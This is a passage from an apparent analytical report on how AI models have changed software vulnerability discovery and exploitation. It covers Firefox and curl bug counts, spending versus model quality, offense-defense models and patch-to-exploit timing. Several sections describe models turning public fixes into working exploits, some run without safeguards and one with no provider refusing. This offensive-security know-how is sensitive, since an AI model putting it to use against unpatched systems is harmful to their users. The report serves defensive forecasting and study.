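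Experiments with people also show progress over the past year. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which novices and technically skilled users had eight hours to solve security puzzles with chatbots running the best models of August 2025. Both groups found the harder puzzles very difficult. RAND reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. The improvement comes partly from better models and partly from the switch to agents, which can run the tools themselves, while chatbots only give advice.

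### One jump or a faster trend

The April results have three possible explanations. The new models may have brought forward gains that would have come anyway, in which case later models would fall back towards the old trend. They may have made a permanent jump, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. Or the doubling time may have shortened.

It takes a long time to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the old doubling time is 4.7 months and the best model was 7 months ahead of the trend in April. By December, the lead would still be 7 months if the pace had not changed, zero if the gains had only come early, and 11.5 months if horizons now doubled every 3 months. Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, 3 to 13 months, includes both 7 and 11.5. An index with that much uncertainty could show that the lead had disappeared, but probably not whether it was growing.

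The modest improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is consistent with the old pace, so it doesn't show that progress slowed after April. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would grow by only about a third in two months. A long stall is also unlikely, because models solved Zero Energy, a range that AISI had built to be harder than the ones Mythos Preview completed. Solving it may not have required faster progress, since the old pace would have lengthened horizons 3.3-fold in the eight months from April to December.

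The best argument for a faster trend is that the newest models keep exceeding the fitted lines. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both of Lyptus's trends in February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above AISI's. These repeated underestimates suggest that the doubling time is getting shorter. AISI's finding about token budgets may explain why. Newer models make better use of long runs, and a small fixed budget hides part of this gain.

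The software results suggest that AI progress in general did not accelerate sharply in April. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, and a sharp general acceleration should have shortened it more. The jump may therefore have been specific to security, especially exploitation, where the evidence for it is strongest.

A doubling time of 4 to 6 months reasonably summarizes progress on security tasks from late 2024 to early 2026, when models were given a few million tokens per attempt. The 8-month estimate is out of date. There is good evidence, at least for exploitation, of a jump in April equal to several months of progress. A lasting change of pace is plausible but unproven, and testing for one will require tasks that would take an expert days or weeks.

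## Vulnerabilities found in real software, and whether better models or more spending explain them

In April 2026, when the newest models jumped ahead of the trend on security tests, the number of vulnerabilities that companies fixed in their own software also rose sharply. These counts measure discovery more directly than most benchmarks do, and they have no maximum score. But nobody kept the amount of searching constant, so a rising count can come from a better model, a better scaffold or a larger budget. Firefox has the most detailed public record because its developer, Mozilla, has described the searches before and after the jump.

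### Firefox, from 22 flaws to 423 fixes

In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. Early in 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find known vulnerabilities in old versions of the browser. It found many, but it could have seen them in its training data, so they had it search the current version. After twenty minutes, it reported a serious memory flaw. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

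Mozilla then built its own scaffold. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes for the whole month. Outside researchers reported 41 of the other 152 bugs. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third with fuzzing and other techniques. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73%.

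| Period | Count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 per month | Security fixes from all sources |
| Two weeks in early 2026 | 22 | Vulnerabilities from Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 per month | Security fixes from all sources |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | 271 | Bugs from Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview |
| April 2026 | 423 | Security fixes from all sources |
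| Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | CVEs fixed in one release |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to any memory error that normal browsing could trigger, without checking whether anyone can exploit it. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. One of the bugs that Mozilla made public was 15 years old and another was 20. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, could be triggered only by a table with more than 65,535 rows.

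Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Its earlier experiments, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false alarms to be practical, partly because the models only read the code. The new scaffold uses Mozilla's existing fuzzing system and lets a model write and run tests. Mozilla started on a small scale with Opus 4.6, which already found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, and then ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so the 423 fixes also reflect how quickly Mozilla could repair what it found.

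Mozilla used the same scaffold for all the models, so its numbers allow a rough comparison between them. Mythos Preview led to about 308 of April's fixes, roughly eight times as many as the 37 or so from the other models. But Mozilla has not published how much it spent on each model, and it may have used Mythos Preview for most of the searching. However, the other models had already found some of the easier bugs in February and March, which left harder ones for Mythos Preview. The twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 is even harder to interpret, because the team, the scaffold and probably the budget changed along with the model.

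It is also unclear which version of the model Mozilla used. Its "early version" may have been the early checkpoint that AISI tested, which was only about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks. If so, finding the 271 bugs did not require the later version's lead in exploitation.

Mozilla wrote in April that Firefox has a limited number of defects and that finding them all is becoming possible. By October, the searches had not come close to that. According to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them (65%) high-severity. The share was 66% among the 271 vulnerabilities from April, so the searches were still finding serious flaws six months later.

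### The record across the industry

Epoch AI counted high-severity and critical CVEs from 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but the organizations had used the model through Project Glasswing, so they were also searching harder for vulnerabilities than most organizations.

Several large companies reported record numbers of vulnerabilities that summer. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Google fixed 433 in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google's own staff and tools found 401 of the 433, but the other 32 are still almost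 three times the previous year's total. Chrome's director of engineering credited advances in AI models and "a corresponding investment", the same two causes Mozilla gives.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) is the most detailed study of the overall numbers. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives its main figures. Disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Most of that increase came from N-days, possibly because attackers use AI to work out exploits from published patches.

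Other counts of exploited flaws differ. In late July, Claims Journal found no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Google counted 141 by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The two lists have different rules, and Google's data include August, when the number of exploited zero-days reached 22. On either count, exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure since January.

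Google also compared flaws that AI had probably discovered with all the others. Half of the AI discoveries would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 58% of the AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium.

This comparison is weak evidence that AI is better at finding serious flaws. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical software instead of scanning broadly. Researchers may also be more likely to mention AI when a discovery is impressive. Google adds that public data undercount AI discoveries, so some of the flaws in the other group were probably also found by AI.

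A US government report from late September counted more than 67,000 new CVEs so far in 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. That would take about 9,000 a month for the rest of the year, fewer than in August. At August's pace, the total would be about 102,000.

CVE numbers were also growing long before Mythos Preview. Submissions to the US national database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first three months of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier, only slightly above that trend, and the clear break came afterwards. To measure the effect of new models, a forecaster should therefore compare the 2026 total with what the earlier trend would have produced.

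### Why counts of vulnerabilities mislead

A CVE is an administrative record, and the rules for creating one vary. Until recently, Mozilla bundled most of the bugs it found itself into a few CVEs. Firefox 150 had three such bundles, of 154, 55 and 107 bugs, so 316 bugs appeared as three CVEs. Opus 4.6's 22 finds had led to 22 CVEs. Judged by CVE counts, the search with the newer model would seem to have found far less.

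Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each of these bugs because the CVE rules may change. A chart of Firefox CVEs would show a huge increase between April and October, even though the April release fixed more bugs. If the rules do change, other companies' CVE totals could also jump, even if they find no more flaws than before.

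Many discoveries never become CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer note that companies do not have to request CVEs for flaws they find internally, and according to Mozilla some browser developers don't request them. This matters more now that large companies find most of their flaws themselves. A company that starts disclosing more of these flaws will appear to have less secure software.

Counts for recent months start out too low because vulnerabilities take time to reach the public record. Epoch AI expected its figures for April and May to keep growing for this reason. The delay is now much longer for some vulnerabilities found by AI. Five months into Project Glasswing, fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer. A sudden rise in CVEs may therefore come from people working through a backlog rather than from a new model.

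Projects also rate severity differently. Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit any serious memory error, while the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, increasingly classify unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. One project could therefore record a high-severity vulnerability for the same kind of error that another records as an ordinary bug.

Duplicates inflate counts of reports, though not of CVEs. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, describes several people running the same tools on his code and sending in the same findings (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). The number of reports a project receives therefore depends partly on how many people have a good scanner.

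### How much could spending explain?

Epoch AI argues that the rise in vulnerabilities found does not prove a jump in ability, because spending rose at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI started a similar program called Daybreak. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size.

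When extra money goes to programs that nobody has searched with AI before, the number of flaws found can rise almost in proportion to spending. On a single program, each new flaw costs more to find than the last, as the model of distinct finds predicts, so ten times the budget may bring only two or three times as many flaws. Spending is therefore a better explanation for the rise across the industry than for the rise in Firefox, which Anthropic and Mozilla had already searched with Opus 4.6. But spending could still explain the Firefox rise, because a search that covers each file only once or twice is still finding the easy flaws.

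The dates also suggest that models older than Mythos Preview were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, but Firefox fixes had already more than doubled by February. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg dates the arrival of large numbers of high-quality reports to around March.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

AISLE, which sells its own system for finding vulnerabilities, argued that small, cheap models can do much of the work of finding them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased, using a single prompt and no tools. All eight models recognized a serious 17-year-old buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was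 much harder. Only one model fully explained it, and another called the code robust.

This is not a fair test of discovery, because most of the difficulty in a real search is deciding which of thousands of functions to examine, and Fort had already done that. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models also received detailed context and hints. In the FreeBSD test, for example, the prompt explained that the data came from the network. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that small models can find the flaws on their own, but he claims that a good scaffold could select the code for them.

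After a reader objected, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely for the flawed code as for the repaired code. At that ratio, if one function in a thousand were vulnerable, a warning would raise the chance that a given function is vulnerable from 0.1% to about 0.15%. Ordinary safe code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that closely resembles the flawed one, but the original result of eight out of eight shows very little by itself.

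Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, is a much better test. Fort built a simple scanner that gives a model one whole file at a time, asks for possible flaws, and has the same model review them in several rounds. Across six models with three runs each, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in its 1,653-line file in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. The review rounds seem to have removed most of the false alarms, though Fort counted only those about this flaw.

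Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one bug, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. Running the models, including for similar work on OpenBSD, cost under $100.

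This shows that a cheap model can find real flaws without being told where to look, but not that it can replace an expensive one. When Fort tested the six models on the 26-year-old error, they found it in 17 of 19 runs, but a small model had discovered it in the first place, so small models were bound to be capable of finding it. On an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found earlier, the full GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4-nano in one. Fort had chosen that flaw because the scanner detected it most reliably, and the models missed some of the other flaws AISLE had found altogether.

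Running the small model repeatedly could still be better value for flaws it can find. If GPT-5.4-nano really finds the OpenSSL flaw a third of the time, eight runs give a 96% chance of finding it at least once. At Fort's listed prices, eight runs cost about a third less than one run of GPT-5.4, assuming both models use the same number of tokens per run. However, three runs are far too few to establish that success rate, and eight runs also produce more false alarms to check.

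### What the models found in curl

curl is a hard target because experts and automated tools have examined its 176,000 lines for decades. In the eight to ten months before the first Mythos scan, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, with low severity. They judged three to be documented behavior and one to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools.

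Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but the next release makes that doubtful. It came out in June and fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. AISLE (2026) attributes the record to a wave of research that followed Stenberg's post about Mythos. So curl still had many flaws, and a single scan with an unknown budget had missed most of them. A longer search with the same model might have found more.

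The same thing happened again in August. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports Stenberg's announcement that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs within days. Stenberg had published the other tools' results first, so AISLE could not have chosen a favorable comparison afterwards. But AISLE doesn't disclose its budget or the models it used, so its success could come from a better scaffold, more searching or different blind spots.

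AISLE's search did not find everything in curl either. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reviews them in detail.

| Search of curl | Reported as vulnerabilities | Accepted by the maintainers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1, low severity | 20% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 within days, all low severity | 21% |
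| Anthropic's scanner, November | 45 | 5, all low severity | 11% |

### False alarms and severity

In its main reply to the skeptics, Epoch AI argues that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery comes from reporting fewer false positives and judging severity better. This would matter even if older models could find the same flaws, because checking reports takes the most human time. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, also noticed the low rate of false positives. Epoch AI suggests that the model's skill at exploitation helps keep this rate low, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

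The curl results partly support this reply. Anthropic's service labeled all 45 problems in the November report as vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed on only 5 (11%), but another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 91% of the problems were real. Only one was completely wrong. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities.

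This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which contractors agreed exactly with 89% of Mythos Preview's severity ratings. The two results can both be right, because Anthropic doesn't disclose which model runs the scanning service, curl had recently raised its requirements, and the contractors may judge more generously than people who know how the program is used. The maintainers' judgment is the relevant one for forecasting how much work AI reports will cause.

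More accurate reports also don't necessarily reduce the work. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project then moved all reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker so anyone could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls the change a survival strategy.

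### An experiment that would settle the question

To separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending, researchers would run an old and a new model on the same version of a program, with the same scaffold and the same budget, and repeat the test at several budget levels. They should set the budgets in dollars as well as tokens, because a newer model may cost more per token. Maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers would count the distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities at each severity level.

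Firefox would be a good place to test whether better models or more spending explain the increase in flaws found. Mozilla could return to the code from just before April and run Opus 4.6 with the budget it gave Mythos Preview. Suppose Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws with Anthropic's original budget and 90 with the larger one, while Mythos Preview found 270. Spending would then explain a roughly fourfold increase and the better model a threefold one. Mozilla would also have to rerun Mythos Preview on the same code, because a model does not find exactly the same flaws each time. Scoring both models against the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found earlier would favor Mythos Preview.

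Fort's scanner comes fairly close to this design, since six models searched the same files with the same scaffold. But the comparison did not include Mythos Preview, gave each model the same number of runs instead of the same budget, and measured success on only a few flaws.

In Anthropic's private test on OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run per entry point, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes at the two lowest levels as Opus 4.6, far less than the twelvefold rise in Firefox. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because crashes are not distinct vulnerabilities and a better model's advantage may be larger on a well-tested browser. The two models also had the same number of runs in the test, rather than the same budget. If Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, as Fort assumed, the same money would have bought about five Opus 4.6 runs per entry point.

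Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison is the best evidence on cost. With the same files, prompts and software, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna found about a fifth more flaws per run than GPT-5.5 at a ninth of the cost, so more spending can't explain the difference. The comparison covers one program and two runs per model, but it suggests that the number of flaws found per dollar rose substantially within a few months.

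## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Making software flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders. A maintainer can use a report of a flaw to repair the program, and an attacker can use the same report to learn where the program is weak. Which side benefits more from a discovery depends on which acts on it first.

Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch, ship it and get people to install it. Attackers have to find the flaw or learn about it from someone else's patch, then write an exploit and reach a machine that is still vulnerable. AI speeds up reading, writing and testing code, so it helps attackers until the exploit is finished but helps defenders only until the patch is written. Shipping the patch depends on release schedules, and installing it depends on millions of users and administrators.

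Defenders try to find a zero-day flaw before attackers do. Once a fix is public, the flaw becomes an N-day, and attackers try to write an exploit before users install the fix. Better models could help defenders with zero-days and attackers with N-days.

### When both sides search more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled the race for zero-days. In their model, a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and a defender independently finds D and fixes them. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

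zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and it reaches zero when both find everything. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and helps defenders after that. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox or Linux contains, so we can't tell whether either has reached that point.

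The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find more of the same flaws than human experts do, which would favor the defender. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, two runs of GLM-5.3 on the same program found 127 and 115 flaws, with 82 in common. If a defender had made the first run and an attacker the second, the attacker would have held 33 flaws that the defender had missed. If the runs had found flaws independently among the 265 known ones, the attacker would have held about 60 that the defender had missed. Using the same AI model as the attacker therefore gives a defender a real advantage, but still leaves the attacker with many flaws to use.

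The model also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern. They are right about the final outcome, but the shift towards defense can take a very large amount of searching. The table applies their idea to the invented program from earlier, which has 40 flaws in four groups from easy to very hard.

| Attacker's runs | Defender's runs | Flaws only the attacker has |
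|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.3 |

When both sides search equally, the attacker keeps about three zero-days whether each side makes 10 runs or 1,000, because harder flaws come within reach as the easy ones disappear. A tenfold lead in search matters much more, leaving the attacker with 0.4 zero-days if the defender has the lead and 10.3 if the attacker does.

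This is an argument for giving defenders the best models first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Lee and Barry estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, so the head start is short. The head start also helps little until patches are released, and Anthropic's findings have been slow to reach maintainers.

### Whether flaws run out

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, has framed an older version of this dispute as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find, but if they are dense, attackers find others.

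About two decades ago, Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If a program has a limited number of flaws and each is equally likely to turn up next, the rate should fall exponentially as people fix them. Rescorla looked for such a fall in four operating systems. Three showed no convincing decline, and other factors might have explained the decline in the fourth.

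In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter replied with better data on OpenBSD, a system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the version that introduced it. The oldest version in the study contained 87 of them. Developers fixed 51 of those 87 in the first six release periods, each about six months long, and only 21 in the last six. This decline in the rate of fixes was statistically strong but slow, and the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years.

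Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched, so a fall in reports might mean that fewer flaws remained or that researchers had lost interest. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner found that the number of vulnerability fixes at Mozilla rose and fell with the number of people making them, and saw no sign that vulnerabilities were running out. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both had become more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

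Flaws found with AI show that both sides of this dispute were partly right. Reports of flaws in OpenBSD declined, yet Claude Mythos Preview still found one there from 1998. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in one month of 2026, after years of apparent improvement. The earlier declines probably reflected how many flaws people could find with the methods of the time. A better method lets people find more flaws, but the number left for that method to find may then decline too.

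### When it is worth publishing a fix

If flaws are dense, finding and fixing them can even do harm, because publishing the fix tells attackers about the flaw. Rescorla compared the expected damage in the two cases. Publishing leads to attacks on machines without the fix, at a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability p. The attacker can then exploit it in secret, at a cost C_priv, until someone notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Publishing reduces the damage only if

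p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that a second party independently finds 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. If the chance of rediscovery is 20%, publishing a vulnerability is worthwhile only if secret attacks using it would do more than four times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication. The threshold falls to equal damage at 50% and a quarter as much at 80%.

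AI probably raises p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, because many people now search the same programs with the same few models. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has it. The usual practice of giving a company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before going public depends partly on that assumption. A higher p strengthens the case for publishing, but AI also raises C_pub, the harm done by publishing, because attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit faster. Nobody has measured either change well enough to say which is larger, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly users install the fix.

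### Mozilla's prediction and the flow of new code

Mozilla expects defenders to win. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single bug, while defenders had to protect all the code with tools that missed such bugs. That advantage shrinks if machines can find whatever an expert can. Mozilla has seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher could not have found, and takes this as a sign that better models will not uncover new kinds of flaws. But the bugs found by a model from early 2026 are weak evidence of what later models will find.

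The October release showed that earlier searches had not found all of Firefox's vulnerabilities, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports another 81 in November. That is far fewer than the 271 from April, but the difference is not reliable evidence of a decline because the two searches used different models and their budgets are unknown. A fair test would run the same model with the same budget on the April code after all known flaws had been repaired.

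Developers also keep adding flaws. If they add g flaws a month and defenders find a share f of the remaining ones each month, the number of undiscovered flaws settles at g/f. With 20 new flaws a month and a share of 10%, the total is 200. Doubling the share to 20% lowers it to 100. But if AI also helps developers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, g doubles to 40 and the total returns to 200.

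Ozment and Schechter's data show how widely g could vary. In the versions of OpenBSD they studied, new and changed code had between 0 and 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI-written code in large projects. Mozilla is concerned that such code may become too complicated for people to understand. Flaws could then become harder to find as fast as models get better at finding them.

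Defenders can reduce g by searching code before they release it. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw this way. If such searches catch half of all new flaws, 40 a month falls back to 20. Attackers gain nothing from a flaw that never reaches users, so this is one of the few uses of AI discovery that helps only defenders. Schneier on Security suggests that finding and fixing flaws this way could become a routine stage of software development, but calls this speculation.

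### From a published fix to an exploit

The best evidence that attackers gain comes from N-days, which are vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed and usually fixed. An attacker can usually find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the security fix. This used to take weeks of specialized work. The WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit.

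In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues measured how quickly Anthropic's models could do this work (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). They tested the models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 fixes to the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the models saw the changes to the source code. For Windows, the models had only the compiled programs from before and after the fix, partly reconstructed code and Microsoft's short public notices. Each model had three attempts per flaw and ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards.

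| Test | Opus 4.8, crashes | Opus 4.8, exploits | Mythos Preview, crashes | Mythos Preview, exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 fixes | 11 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Windows kernel, 21 fixes | 15 | 0 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting only the fastest attempt for each. The Windows exploits cost a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Opus 4.8 caused nearly as many Windows crashes as Mythos Preview but completed no exploit, so a forecaster who tracked only crashes would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

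Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and with 5 of the other 7. A crash is not an exploit, but one of the model's full exploits used a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Administrators who postpone patches because of such ratings may therefore be taking a larger risk than they think.

These exploits are not complete attacks. The Firefox tests ran only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

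Four months later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, against the whole browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so a fix becomes visible before the release that contains it. The model used these fixes to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. No company running the model refused the requests.

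The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or over $16,000 per version. An attacker who planned to attack many releases could spread this cost further. The six successes are also not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a vulnerability that had a published fix with a separate, unpublished one that got around Firefox's protections. Mozilla fixed the unpublished vulnerability on October 27, which should make later attacks harder. A similar effort against Chrome, also costing around $100,000, failed.

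Both browsers now release updates weekly. If fixes become public at an even rate through the week and ship in the next release, about 71% are public for more than 48 hours before users can get them, and about 93% for more than 12 hours, GLM-5.3's fastest time. Weekly releases therefore shorten the period of danger but don't end it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove this part of the delay. Mozilla already keeps most detailed bug reports private for several months, but the changed code can reveal the flaw without them.

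Attackers have already moved this fast outside the laboratory. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in the programming tool Marimo less than 10 hours after disclosure. Defenders may therefore have less than a day to respond, though these cases don't show that the attackers used AI.

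### Automatic repair

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, tested systems on both finding and repairing software flaws. According to DARPA, the seven finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws in real open-source programs and repaired 43 of them, or 80%, without human help. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of those. The average cost was about $152 per task. Schneier on Security overstates the result by describing the 54 planted flaws as new vulnerabilities.

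Defense is not necessarily cheaper than attack, even though the challenge's $152 is far below the $2,000 for a Windows exploit a year later. The challenge used different programs, and its price covers only computing, not a maintainer's review of the patch or the work of testing and installing it on every machine.

Later models still do well once they know where a flaw is, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in CyberGym-E2E. Anthropic has published advice for maintainers on using "patching agents", which write fixes and test them. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes. Such fixes save work only if maintainers can trust them. A patch has to stop every way of triggering the flaw, not just the one in the report, without breaking the rest of the program. Tests can catch many mistakes, but a maintainer still has to judge whether the change is right.

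### Getting patches installed

A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that Xiao and colleagues regard as fairly quick, takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of the machines in an organization and forces a restart on day 11. Many organizations take weeks or months because, as Axios explains, they often test patches first to avoid crashes, and many fixes require shutting systems down temporarily.

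When attackers write exploits faster, machines are exposed for longer unless their owners also patch faster. For example, if the owners of 1,000 machines install a patch at an even pace over 60 days and attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, half the machines are patched in time. The other 500 are exposed for 15 days on average, a total of 7,500 machine-days. If the exploit is ready at once, all 1,000 machines are exposed for an average of 30 days, or 30,000 machine-days. To bring that back down to 7,500, the owners would have to finish patching in 15 days.

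Once attackers can turn a patch into an exploit in an hour, doing it in a minute barely increases users' exposure, while each day saved in installing the patch still reduces it. The remaining danger from better models is that attackers can exploit many more patches, including those for flaws that once weren't worth the effort. When defenders search for flaws on a large scale, they also give attackers more patches to study, as with Firefox's 423 fixes in April.

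### Proof and detection

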